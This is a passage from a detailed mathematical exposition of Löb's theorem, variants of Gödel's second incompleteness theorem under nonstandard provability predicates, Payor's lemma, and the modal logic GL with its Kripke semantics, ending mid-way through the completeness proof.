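The ordinary theorem follows from the formalized one. If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ □(□A → A) by D1, so T ⊢ □A by the formalized theorem, and the hypothesis gives T ⊢ A. To derive the formalized theorem from the ordinary one, let X be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A and work in T. Suppose that X and □A → A are both provable. By D3, it is provable that □A → A is provable, so □A is provable by D2. Then A is provable, by D2 again. So T ⊢ □X → X, and Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ X.

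That second derivation uses D3, and without D3 one version can hold while the other fails. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, proves the ordinary theorem from weaker conditions. Suppose, for example, that □ satisfies D1, D2 and, in place of D3, only □□A → □□□A. Suppose also that T ⊢ □A → A, and let B be a sentence equivalent in T to (□B ∧ □□B) → A. Now assume □B and □□B in T. The weaker condition gives □□□B. So B, □B and □□B are all provable, which makes A provable, and □A → A then gives A. Hence T proves (□B ∧ □□B) → A, and so proves B. Applying D1 twice gives □B and □□B, so T proves A.

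The formalized version no longer holds in general after this change. Given D1 and D2, it is equivalent to D3. It later became the characteristic axiom of the modal logic GL, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it first appeared in modal notation in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics.

### From each theorem to the other

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥, since reflection for ⊥ is Con(T).

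Saul Kripke found an argument in the other direction, which applies the second theorem to T + ¬A instead of T. Suppose T proves □A → A but not A.

1. Since T does not prove A, the theory T + ¬A is consistent.
2. T + ¬A proves ¬A and □A → A, so it proves ¬□A.
3. T proves that ¬□A is equivalent to Con(T + ¬A), because a proof of A in T is easy to turn into a contradiction in T + ¬A, and the other way round.
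4. So T + ¬A proves Con(T + ¬A).
5. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬A is inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

This explains why T cannot prove reflection for an unprovable A. If it did, then T + ¬A would prove its own consistency.

The argument still uses the sentence B implicitly. In T + ¬A, the sentence □B → A is equivalent to ¬□B, so B is equivalent to its own unprovability in T. Because T ⊢ A → B, any proof of B from ¬A yields a proof of B in T alone, so B is provable in T + ¬A if and only if it is provable in T. Löb's sentence B is therefore a Gödel sentence for T + ¬A.

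### A proof with a program

Oberhoff's *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) derives incompleteness from Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. As in Heck's argument, if a theory with only true theorems were complete, a search through all its proofs would be such an algorithm.

Löb's theorem also has a direct proof in terms of programs. LessWrong's *Löb's theorem and computer programs* restates "X is provable" as "ProofSeeker(X) halts", where ProofSeeker(X) is the program that searches for a proof of X. Let P be a program that searches for a T-proof of the sentence "if P halts, then A" and halts if it finds one. P refers to its own source code, and a standard theorem of computability theory guarantees that such a program exists.

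Suppose that T ⊢ □A → A. We reason in T. If P halts, then it has found a proof of "if P halts, then A". "P halts" is also provable, because a finished computation can be written out as a proof. So A is provable, and by the hypothesis A holds. Thus T proves "if P halts, then A". Since P searches for a proof of this statement, it finds one and halts. T can verify that run, so T proves that P halts, and hence proves A.

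The sentence "if P halts, then A" serves as B. A program's access to its own code replaces the diagonal lemma, and the provability of finished computations replaces D3. That provability is still formalized Σ1-completeness, so this proof still requires the work of establishing D3.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem has an application in game theory that led to a simpler relative of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot, which Gross and colleagues also discuss, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let X be "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself". Then X is equivalent to □X, which makes it a Henkin sentence.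 By Löb's theorem X is provable, so the two copies cooperate. (A real program must give up its search at some point, and this requires a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

In February 2023, Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* published a lemma by James Payor that serves the same purpose: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof takes six lines:

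1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's Lemma uses neither an auxiliary fixed point nor D3. Critch applies the lemma to a group of agents. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean that every member's proof system proves x. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □x → x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes this implication as the group's trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Together, the agents' policies give □(□x → x) → x, so by the lemma everyone cooperates. Critch says the logic takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

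Payor's hypothesis is at least as strong as Löb's, because □x → x follows from it using only D1 and D2 (line 4). For the standard Prov, the two hypotheses are equivalent. The formalized version of Löb's theorem gives □(□x → x) → □x, and line 2 gives the converse, so T proves that □x and □(□x → x) are equivalent. For provability in T, then, Payor's lemma proves nothing beyond what Löb's theorem proves. Its advantage is that it applies to operators for which Löb's theorem fails.

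Probability is the main candidate. Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust", so that the formalized theorem reads "if you have trust, you have belief". This is wrong for uncertain beliefs. A forecaster who gives rain a 1% chance may be nearly certain that her forecasts are accurate, but that gives her no reason to expect rain.

Payor's proof works better here because line 2 needs only the rule that if ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ □A → □B, rather than all of D2. "Has a probability of at least 90%" satisfies this rule, since a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it. It does not satisfy D2, because if A → B and A each have a probability of 90%, B may have only 80%. Demski hopes for a general decision procedure based on the lemma, but has not yet found a satisfactory one for the probabilistic case.

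### Löb's theorem as a type

Löb's proof is constructive: its eleven lines show how to turn a proof of □A → A into a proof of A. A blind search for a proof of A would also succeed, but only because the theorem guarantees that there is one. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) derives the constructive form of the theorem from computable versions of Σ1-completeness and the diagonal lemma. The derivation then yields the function that converts the one proof into the other. The modal language cannot express this stronger statement, because □A means only that A has a proof.

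Gross and colleagues treat Löb's theorem as a statement about programs, using the Curry–Howard correspondence, which identifies propositions with types and proofs with programs of those types. A proof of X → Y is a program that turns any input of type X into an output of type Y. They read □X as the type of source code for programs of type X, so a program of type □X → X is an interpreter, which runs that code to get a result. The theorem turns the code of a program of type □X → X into the code of a program of type X.

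The fixed point B becomes a quine, a program that prints its own source code. It does this by filling the gap in a template with a quotation of the template, as in Heck's English example. Gross and colleagues use the same trick to build a type H that is interchangeable with □H → X, and from it they derive Löb's theorem in about a hundred lines of Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant.

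Their shortest version, at twelve lines, adds the theorem to a small language as a primitive operation instead of proving it, and shows that the resulting language is consistent. Given a program f of type □X → X, the operation produces a program löb(f) of type X. Running löb(f) means running f on the source code of löb(f). This does not loop, because f receives its input as code and cannot execute it.

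If f could execute any code, the loop would reappear. Suppose a language in which every program halts could define an interpreter of type □X → X for every type X. Löb's theorem would then produce a program of every type, including the empty type, which corresponds to ⊥ and has no programs. So such a language cannot contain its own interpreter if it satisfies the theorem, just as a consistent T cannot prove all instances of reflection. The language Fω has a self-interpreter even though all its programs halt, but it has no separate syntax for types, so the theorem in this form does not apply to it.

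Without the boxes, Löb's theorem would be (X → X) → X. This is the type of the Y combinator, the standard device for defining recursive functions in the lambda calculus. *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator* (2016) shows how closely the two derivations match. The Y combinator provides a program for every type, including the empty one, but some of these programs never stop. Curry's paradox has the same computational form. When Gross and colleagues replace "provable" with "true" in their program for the Santa Claus sentence, the program has to evaluate itself before it can return anything, so it runs forever.

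Programmers have also made practical use of the formalized theorem's form. Piponi (2006), in *From Löb's Theorem to Spreadsheet Evaluation*, reads □A as a container of values of type A, such as the cells of a spreadsheet. Each formula computes one value from the whole sheet of values, so its type is □A → A, and a sheet of formulas has the type □(□A → A). A function of type □(□A → A) → □A turns the sheet of formulas into a sheet of values by giving every formula access to the finished sheet, including cells not yet computed. This works as long as no cell depends on itself.

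## How the choice of provability predicate changes the result

Prov(x) follows the definition of a proof step by step, but other formulas are true of exactly the same numbers. The simplest example comes from Andrzej Mostowski. Let ProvM(x) be the formula

Prov(x) ∧ x ≠ ⌜0=1⌝.

Since T is consistent, 0 = 1 is not a theorem, so the extra clause excludes no theorems and ProvM is true of exactly the theorems of T. But PA trivially proves ¬ProvM(0=1), because ProvM(0=1) contains the clause ⌜0=1⌝ ≠ ⌜0=1⌝.

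Two formulas can define the same set of theorems even though T proves different things about them. T cannot prove that Prov and ProvM are equivalent, since T would then prove Con(T). Logicians call the second incompleteness theorem intensional because it depends on how a formula describes the numbers that satisfy it, as well as on which numbers those are. A result that depends only on which numbers satisfy the formula is called extensional.

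In this section, a provability predicate of T is any formula Pr(x) such that, for every sentence A, T ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ Pr(A). □A is short for Pr(A), whichever predicate is under discussion. Prov is always the standard predicate, and Con(T) is always ¬Prov(0=1). Every provability predicate satisfies D1. The proof that T does not prove its Gödel sentence uses no other property of the predicate, so this half of the first incompleteness theorem holds for every provability predicate.

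ProvM also satisfies D3, so it must violate D2. T proves 0 ≠ 0 → 0 = 1, so if ProvM satisfied both D1 and D2, T would prove ProvM(0≠0) → ProvM(0=1). Since T proves ¬ProvM(0=1), it would then prove ¬ProvM(0≠0). ProvM excludes only the sentence 0 = 1, so T would also prove ¬Prov(0≠0). That is equivalent to Con(T), which T cannot prove if it is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem.

### Rosser predicates

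Mostowski's formula rules out one sentence by name. A Rosser predicate treats all sentences alike. ProvR(x) is the formula

"some p codes a proof of x, and no q smaller than p codes a proof of the negation of x".

This extra clause also excludes nothing if T is consistent. Now let A be any sentence that T refutes, and let n code a proof of ¬A. PA proves ¬ProvR(A) in three steps:

1. None of the numbers from 0 to n codes a proof of A, because T is consistent. PA can check these cases one by one, so it proves that every code of a proof of A is greater than n̄.
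2. PA also proves that n̄ codes a proof of ¬A.
3. Hence PA proves that any proof of A comes after a proof of ¬A and does not count.

Since T refutes 0 = 1, PA proves ¬ProvR(0=1).

The same three steps give Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem, which assumes only that T is consistent. Let R be a sentence with T ⊢ R ↔ ¬ProvR(R). If T ⊢ R, then T ⊢ ProvR(R) by D1, so T also refutes R. If T ⊢ ¬R, then T ⊢ ¬ProvR(R) by the three steps above, so T also proves R. A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes R.

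Since T proves ¬ProvR(0=1), the second incompleteness theorem implies that ProvR fails at least one of D2 and D3. Which of them fail depends on the order of the proofs, as Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy neither condition. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna found some that satisfy D2, as did Toshiyasu Arai, who also found others that satisfy D3.

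Non-standard models make this variety possible. In a model of T + ¬Con(T), every sentence has a "proof", so A and ¬A both have one, and the order of these proofs affects which of the two counts as provable. One can rearrange the proofs whose codes are non-standard without changing what T proves about any particular standard number.

No rearrangement of the proofs gives ProvR the property S → □S for all Σ1 sentences, from which D3 follows for the standard predicate. Let S be a Σ1 sentence equivalent in T to "some proof of ¬S comes before every proof of S". Then T ⊢ ProvR(S) → ¬S. If T also proved S → ProvR(S), it would prove ¬S. Since T is consistent, there would then be a proof of ¬S and none of S, which makes S true. But T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it would also prove S, contradicting its consistency.

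### Feferman's consistent initial segments

In 1960 Solomon Feferman found an example that leaves the rules of proof alone. As *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) describes it, he kept the proof predicate and the numbering fixed and varied only the formula that represents the set of axioms. Take T to be PA. For each x, let PA|x be the set of axioms of PA whose codes are at most x. Feferman's formula AxF(x) is

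"x codes an axiom of PA, and PA|x is consistent".

ProvF(x) is the formula "x has a proof from sentences that satisfy AxF". For each ordinary number n, PA proves that PA|n̄ is consistent, because it proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. PA therefore proves, separately for each of its axioms, that the axiom satisfies AxF. So ProvF is true of exactly the theorems of PA.

PA also proves ¬ProvF(0=1). Working in PA, suppose there is a proof of 0 = 1 from sentences that satisfy AxF. The proof must use at least one such sentence, because PA proves that logic alone is consistent. Let m be the largest code of the sentences it uses. Since m satisfies AxF, PA|m is consistent. But every axiom in the proof has a code of at most m, so PA|m proves 0 = 1, a contradiction.

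PA cannot prove the generalisation that every axiom satisfies AxF, because Con(PA) would follow from it. In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), there is a least m for which PA|m is inconsistent. That m is non-standard, and ProvF ignores all axioms from m onwards. The sentence ¬ProvF(0=1) therefore means only that the consistent part of PA is consistent.

According to Kurahashi, ProvF satisfies D1, D2 and S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. It does not satisfy D3, because "PA|x is consistent" contains an unbounded "for all", so ProvF(A) is not a Σ1 sentence and S → □S does not apply to it. Feferman also showed that the second incompleteness theorem holds whenever the formula for the axioms is Σ1.

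### Kreisel's two Henkin sentences

Kreisel showed in 1953 that a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to the statement that it is provable, can be either provable or refutable, depending on the choice of provability predicate. A pair like his, with one provable and one refutable Henkin sentence, is easy to build if the language has a symbol for the substitution function from the diagonal lemma, because a sentence can then contain a term whose value is its own code.

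- For the provable one, let Pr₁(x) be Prov(x) ∨ x = j, where j is a term for the code of Pr₁(j). The sentence Pr₁(j) is Prov(j) ∨ j = j, which T proves. It is a theorem, so adding it to the list of theorems changes nothing.
- For the refutable one, let Pr₂(x) be Prov(x) ∧ x ≠ k, where k is a term for the code of Pr₂(k). The sentence Pr₂(k) is Prov(k) ∧ k ≠ k, which T refutes. It is not a theorem, so removing it from the list changes nothing.

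Both formulas are provability predicates of T, and each sentence is literally the claim that it has the property in question. Two years later, Löb's theorem separated the two cases. T proves Prov(j), and therefore proves that Pr₁ and Prov are equivalent. Pr₁ thus satisfies D1 to D3, so its Henkin sentence must be provable. Pr₂ violates D2 for the same reason as Mostowski's formula. If D2 held, T could use the logical truth 0 = 1 → Pr₂(k) to derive Con(T) from ¬Pr₂(k).

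### Four ways to state consistency

The statement of consistency can vary as well as the predicate. Kurahashi's papers add a schematic version to those of Hilbert and Bernays, Löb and Gödel. From strongest to weakest, the four are:

- Hilbert and Bernays's version: for every formula, if it is provable, then its negation is not. This is a single sentence that quantifies over all codes.
- The schematic version: the sentences ¬(□A ∧ □¬A), one for each A. To prove it, T has to prove every one of them.
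- Löb's version: ¬□(0=1).
- Gödel's version: some formula is not provable.

Each version of the consistency statement implies the next for any provability predicate, but the converses can fail for non-standard ones. Rosser predicates show how the schematic version and Löb's can differ. A Rosser predicate can count both A and ¬A as provable, because a proof of ¬A counts unless a smaller number codes a proof of ¬¬A, and ¬¬A is a different sentence from A. Arai's construction treats A and ¬¬A as the same, so PA proves even Hilbert and Bernays's version for his predicates. Kogure and Kurahashi (2022), in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics*, discuss a Rosser predicate that satisfies D3 and HB1, the condition that if T ⊢ A → B, then T ⊢ □A → □B. T proves Löb's version for this predicate but not the schematic version.

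Robert Jeroslow found that Hilbert and Bernays's version of the second incompleteness theorem does not need D2. Suppose that Pr is a Σ1 formula and that T ⊢ S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. Let J be a Σ1 sentence that T proves equivalent to □¬J.

1. T ⊢ J → □¬J, one half of the fixed point.
2. T ⊢ J → □J, because J is Σ1.
3. T ⊢ ¬(□J ∧ □¬J) → ¬J, from lines 1 and 2.
4. If T proved the consistency statement, it would prove ¬J, and then □¬J by D1.
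5. T would then prove J by the fixed point, so it would be inconsistent.

Jeroslow's choice of sentence makes D2 unnecessary. The Gödel sentence G is equivalent to ¬□G, so ¬G, rather than G, is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. Passing from the provability of □G to that of ¬G then requires a further condition. J, by contrast, is itself Σ1 and is equivalent to □¬J, so □¬J follows from J directly.

Line 3 uses only one instance of the schematic version of consistency, so Jeroslow's theorem covers that version too. It does not cover Löb's version, because Mostowski's predicate ProvM meets the theorem's hypotheses and PA still proves ¬ProvM(0=1). T does not, however, prove that ProvM never applies to both a sentence and its negation. The theorem does not apply to Rosser predicates, which violate its hypothesis about Σ1 sentences.

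### Conditions weaker than D2

D2 combines two simpler properties. Given D1, it is equivalent to HB1 together with condition C. Kurahashi's 2025 paper weakens HB1 to condition E:

- **E:** if T ⊢ A ↔ B, then T ⊢ □A ↔ □B.
- **C:** T ⊢ □A ∧ □B → □(A ∧ B).

With D1 and D3, these are enough to show that T does not prove Löb's version. Let G be equivalent in T to ¬□G.

1. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
2. T ⊢ □□G ↔ □¬G, by E, because T ⊢ □G ↔ ¬G.
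3. T ⊢ □G → □G ∧ □¬G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. T ⊢ □G → □(G ∧ ¬G), by C.
5. T ⊢ □G → □(0=1), by E, since T refutes both G ∧ ¬G and 0 = 1.

If T proved ¬□(0=1), it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which is impossible by D1. The first three lines do not use C, so E and D3 alone show that T does not prove the schematic version.

The result about Löb's version fails if any of the three conditions is dropped, as earlier examples show. Some Rosser predicates satisfy D2, and therefore E and C, but not D3. The Rosser predicate with HB1 and D3 does not satisfy C. Mostowski's formula does not satisfy E, but it does satisfy C because a conjunction is never the excluded sentence 0 = 1.

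Kurahashi also shows that E, C and D3 are strictly weaker than D2 and D3. He chooses a sentence X that is not equivalent in T to any Σ1 sentence, and builds a new predicate □ in stages. At stage m, he considers only formulas with codes below m and starts with those that have a T-proof coded by a number up to m. He then closes this set under three operations:

- adding B if A is in the set and A ↔ B has a proof coded by a number up to m
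- forming conjunctions
- putting □ in front of a member (a standard theorem allows the definition to refer to itself in this way)

□A means that at some stage the set contains A but not X. Every formula that enters the set is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, so X never enters, and □A is true exactly when A is a theorem of T. The closure operations give E, C and D3, so T does not prove ¬□(0=1). But T proves ¬□X directly from the definition. If HB1 held, the logical truth 0 = 1 → X would give □(0=1) → □X, and T would then prove ¬□(0=1). HB1 therefore fails, and so does D2.

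Gödel's version is the weakest of the four statements, so showing that T does not prove it requires the strongest assumptions. Even D1, D2 and D3 are not enough, as Kurahashi shows with a predicate that depends on the complexity of formulas. Under this predicate, a proof p of x counts only if, for every z below p that codes a proof of 0 = 1, x has at most z alternating blocks of quantifiers. For any particular sentence A, T proves that the new predicate and Prov agree on A. If A has five blocks, for example, they agree because T proves that no number below 5 codes a proof of 0 = 1. The new predicate therefore satisfies D1 to D3 for all sentences. But PA proves that some formula does not satisfy the new predicate. If T is consistent, 0 = 1 does not satisfy it. If some z codes a proof of 0 = 1, formulas with more than z blocks do not satisfy it.

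D1 to D3 are schemes with one instance for each sentence, whereas Gödel's version is a single statement about all codes. Montagna closes this gap by requiring T to prove, as single general sentences, that every logical axiom is provable and that the provable formulas are closed under modus ponens. For a Σ1 predicate, these two conditions imply that T does not prove Gödel's version.

The following table gives the main cases. Every row also assumes D1, and Jeroslow's and Montagna's conditions are for Σ1 predicates.

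| Consistency statement | T does not prove it if Pr satisfies | T can prove it if Pr satisfies only |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and Bernays | HB2 and HB3; or S → □S for Σ1 sentences S; or E and D3 | D2, or D3 |
| Schematic | S → □S for Σ1 sentences S; or E and D3 | HB1, HB2 and HB3 |
| Löb | E, C and D3 | HB1 and D3; or C and D3 |
| Gödel | Montagna's two general conditions | D2 and D3 |

In another result from 2025, included in the first row, Kurahashi proved that Hilbert and Bernays's theorem does not need HB1, which they had assumed. Hilbert and Bernays's three conditions are not enough for Löb's version, because some Rosser predicates satisfy all of them.

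Some combinations remain open. For example, nobody knows whether some Σ1 predicate satisfies E and S → □S for all Σ1 sentences S while T proves ¬□(0=1). In *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) chart the possible combinations, each of which corresponds to its own modal logic. They describe the second incompleteness theorem as a family of related theorems.

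### Which of these formulas express consistency?

People usually take the second incompleteness theorem to mean that T cannot prove that it is consistent. In 1986 Detlefsen asked what justifies this reading, given that T proves sentences such as ¬ProvR(0=1). Balthasar Grabmayr's *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) calls this the Stability Problem. To solve it, one has to show that T proves none of the formulas that express its consistency. According to Grabmayr, the classical reply has three steps:

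1. State conditions that every formula must satisfy if it can reasonably be said to express provability in T.
2. State how to build a consistency sentence from such a formula.
3. Prove that T does not prove any sentence built in this way.

Detlefsen doubts that a formula must satisfy the derivability conditions to express provability. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs these conditions, but that does not show that every formula expressing provability satisfies them. Without an independent reason to require them, excluding ProvR because it violates D2 or D3 amounts to excluding it because it is a counterexample.

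Feferman and others reply that a natural predicate has to follow the definition of provability. The resulting criterion, which does not use D3, is that T should prove, as general statements, that every axiom, including the logical ones, satisfies Pr and that Pr is closed under modus ponens (in a system where that is the only rule). The second theorem applies to any predicate that meets this criterion. By induction on the length of proofs, T proves that every line of a T-proof satisfies Pr, so T ⊢ Prov(x) → Pr(x). T therefore proves that ¬Pr(0=1) implies Con(T), and since T does not prove Con(T), it does not prove ¬Pr(0=1).

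The criterion excludes all the counterexamples, though for different reasons. ProvM is not closed under modus ponens. ProvF is closed under modus ponens, but PA does not prove that all of PA's axioms satisfy ProvF. Some of Arai's Rosser predicates and Kurahashi's complexity predicate are provably closed under modus ponens, but T does not prove that they apply to every logical axiom.

Detlefsen could still say that this criterion describes one way of defining the theorems of T, and that a definition with a built-in check for contradictions is another. A mathematician could decide to accept a proof of a sentence only after checking that no smaller code is a proof of its negation. For Hilbert's purposes, it might be enough to know that the results accepted this way never include 0 = 1.

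But PA's proof of ¬ProvR(0=1) also works for many inconsistent theories. Suppose T is inconsistent, but its first proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code than its first proof of 0 = 1. The same three steps still work, since they only require checking the numbers up to the smaller code. PA likewise proves the statements based on Mostowski's formula and on Feferman's construction whether or not the theory is consistent. It never proves Con(T) for an inconsistent T, because Con(T) is then false and PA proves no false sentences. So a proof of one of these substitutes is no evidence that T is consistent. Given this objection, Detlefsen's suggestion about Hilbert is tenable only as a proposal to replace T's notion of a theorem with a more cautious one.

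Feferman's approach keeps the numbering of formulas fixed, but changing the numbering can also change the result. Suppose the theorems of T get even codes and all other formulas get odd codes. The formula "x is even" then picks out the theorems, and PA proves that the code of 0 = 1 is odd. This predicate also satisfies D1, D2 and D3, because PA can decide whether any particular number is even. The diagonal lemma fails, however, because no algorithm can compute these codes, so substitution into a formula no longer corresponds to a computable function on codes. Grabmayr defines precisely what it means for a numbering to be computable and proves that the second theorem holds for every numbering that meets this requirement.

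Albert Visser prefers a formulation that makes no reference to coding. In a 2011 paper, he asked whether the second theorem could be made "coordinate free", like a statement in geometry that does not depend on the choice of axes. For a large class of theories with finitely many axioms, he characterised the consistency statement uniquely, up to provable equivalence in a weak theory of arithmetic, so different codings and natural proof systems give equivalent statements. Feferman's construction poses no problem for these theories. If T has a last axiom, the segment of axioms up to it is the whole of T, so T could prove that the last axiom satisfies AxF only by proving its own consistency.

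PA has infinitely many axioms, and so does every consistent extension of it in the same language. Visser found such theories harder to handle because one still has to choose a formula that describes the axioms. The usual choice is a Σ1 formula that follows the way the axioms are listed, and Prov is the provability predicate built from it.

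## The modal logic GL and its possible-worlds models

The proofs of Löb's theorem used no facts about the standard Prov except a few laws about whole sentences. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is the logic that these laws generate. Its formulas are built from the constant ⊥, the usual connectives, □, and letters p, q, r, … that stand for unspecified sentences. We write ◇A for ¬□¬A. The language has no quantifiers and no names for its own formulas.

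A realization assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter and reads □ as Prov. Under every realization, the axioms and rules of GL are facts about T that earlier sections have proved:

| GL | Source in arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Every propositional tautology | T proves every tautology |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| □(□A → A) → □A (Löb's axiom) | The formalized version of Löb's theorem |
| Modus ponens: from A → B and A, infer B | T has the same rule |
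| Necessitation: from A, infer □A | D1 |

Hence if GL ⊢ A, then T proves every realization of A. Robert Solovay proved the converse for PA in 1976. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not allow a step from an assumption A to □A. GL does not prove p → □p.

### Deriving □A → □□A

The table has no row for D3 because GL can derive it. Let B be the formula A ∧ □A.

1. GL ⊢ □B → □A, because B → A is a tautology. Necessitation puts a box in front of it, and the axiom for D2 distributes the box.
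2. GL ⊢ A → (□B → B). Given A and □B, line 1 yields □A, and A ∧ □A is B.
3. GL ⊢ □A → □(□B → B), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. GL ⊢ □(□B → B) → □B, which is Löb's axiom for B.
5. GL ⊢ □A → □B, from lines 3 and 4.
6. GL ⊢ □B → □□A, because B → □A is a tautology.
7. GL ⊢ □A → □□A, from lines 5 and 6.

Provability logicians used to list □A → □□A as a separate axiom. In *Modal Frame Correspondences and Fixed-Points*, van Benthem (2006) recalls using an argument about possible worlds in 1973 to show that Löb's axiom already implies it. The next day, Dick de Jongh produced a purely modal derivation, which depends on substituting the right formula into Löb's axiom. Saitou and Noguchi regard the derivation as a tedious puzzle and kept □A → □□A as an axiom in their Lean development.

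GL also has theorems that look odd beside those of other modal logics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions □◇A → □B, for any A and B. The derivation starts from the fact that □⊥ implies □¬A, so ◇A implies ¬□⊥, which is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. Hence □◇A implies □(□⊥ → ⊥). By Löb's axiom this implies □⊥, and □⊥ implies □B. In arithmetical terms, if T proves that even one sentence is consistent with T, then T proves every sentence.

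### Why □A → A is not an axiom

Logics of necessity and knowledge usually include □A → A, since what is necessary is true and what someone knows is true. So does S4, the modal logic into which Gödel translated intuitionistic logic in 1933, in a short paper that also treated provability as a modal operator. But adding □A → A to GL as an axiom makes every formula a theorem:

1. □A → A, the new axiom.
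2. □(□A → A), by necessitation.
3. □A, by Löb's axiom.
4. A, from lines 1 and 3.

GL without this addition is consistent, because its axioms are all true and both its rules preserve truth when we count every formula that begins with □ as true. The formula ¬□⊥, the modal form of Con(T), is false on this reading, so GL does not prove it.

The four-line derivation of a contradiction from adding □A → A to GL depends on necessitation. The logic GLS contains all the theorems of GL and every instance of □A → A, but it lacks the necessitation rule and is consistent. If □ is read as provability in a theory whose theorems are all true, every instance of □A → A is true, although the theory cannot prove all of them.

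### Kripke models

Counting all boxed formulas as true shows that ¬□⊥ is not a theorem, but this trick works for few other formulas. Kripke models are a more flexible tool. A Kripke model consists of a non-empty set of worlds, an accessibility relation R between worlds, and a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each letter is true. If w R x, then x is accessible from w. The constant ⊥ is false at every world, and the connectives work as usual within each world. The clause for the box is

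□A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w.

So ◇A is true at w when A is true at some world accessible from w. If no world is accessible from w, then □A is true at w for every A, including ⊥. Such a world resembles a model of T + ¬Con(T), where every sentence has a non-standard "proof".

A frame consists of the worlds and the relation R, without the valuation. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. Some modal formulas are valid on exactly those frames where R has a certain property. For example, □p → □□p is valid on a frame exactly when R is transitive, meaning that w R x and x R y together imply w R y.

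### The frames on which Löb's axiom is valid

Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, is valid on a frame exactly when R is transitive and there is no infinite ascending chain w₀ R w₁ R w₂ R …. The worlds in a chain need not be distinct, so the condition also excludes any world accessible from itself. The proof here is the one van Benthem found in 1973.

Löb's axiom is valid on every transitive frame with no infinite ascending chains. To prove this, suppose that R is transitive and the axiom is false at w under some valuation. Then □(□p → p) is true at w and □p is false there, so p is false at some x accessible from w. Since □p → p is true at x, □p must be false at x, so p is false at some y accessible from x. By transitivity, y is also accessible from w, so □p → p is true at y, and the same reasoning gives a world accessible from y where p is false. Repeating this step produces an infinite ascending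 chain.

If a frame is not transitive or not conversely well-founded, some valuation makes Löb's axiom false at some world.

- Suppose that R is not transitive, so that w R x and x R y but not w R y. Make p false at x and y and true everywhere else. Then □p is false at w because of x. But □p → p is true at every world accessible from w. At x it is true because □p is false there, on account of y. The world y is not accessible from w, and at all other worlds p is true.
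- Suppose that there is an infinite chain starting at w₀. Make p false at the worlds in the chain and true everywhere else. Then □p is false at w₀. Every world in the chain has a successor in the chain where p is false, so □p is false throughout the chain and □p → p is true there. It is also true everywhere else, because p is.

In both cases □(□p → p) is true at a world where □p is false.

Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) point out in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* that no first-order sentence about R can express that there are no infinite ascending chains. However, one short modal formula expresses both this condition and transitivity. A finite transitive frame has no infinite chains exactly when it is irreflexive, meaning that no world is accessible from itself. An infinite chain through finitely many worlds must return to some world, and by transitivity that world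 is then accessible from itself.

The other axioms of GL are valid on all frames, and the rules preserve validity. Every theorem of GL is therefore valid on these frames, so GL does not prove any formula that is false at some world in a model on such a frame.

In a finite model of this kind, each world has a rank, the length of the longest chain of steps that starts there. Dead ends have rank 0. A world of rank 1 leads only to dead ends, and in general every step of R goes to a world of lower rank. The formulas □⊥, □□⊥ and so on measure rank:

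| Rank of the world | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 or more | false | false | false |

The formula consisting of n boxes followed by ⊥ is true exactly at the worlds of rank below n. With one more box, it is true at a world exactly when every world accessible from that world has rank below n, which means that the world itself has rank below n + 1.

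### Completeness

Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is complete for these frames, meaning that every formula valid on all of them is a theorem of GL. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not know that GL was connected to arithmetic. De Jongh and Saul Kripke proved completeness independently. Segerberg showed that a formula only needs to be valid on all finite transitive irreflexive trees to be a theorem of GL. In such a tree, every world other than the root is accessible from the root, and branches never rejoin.

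The proof builds a countermodel for any formula A that GL does not prove. Maggesi and Perini Brogi checked a version of it in the proof assistant HOL Light, following a textbook by George Boolos. Each world is a consistent set of formulas that contains, for every subformula of A, either that subformula or its negation. A set is consistent if GL does not refute the conjunction of its members. Any consistent set of subformulas and negated subformulas extends to a world, because one can take the remaining subformulas in turn and add either the subformula or its negation without creating an inconsistency.

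A letter is true at the worlds that contain it. A world x is accessible from w if

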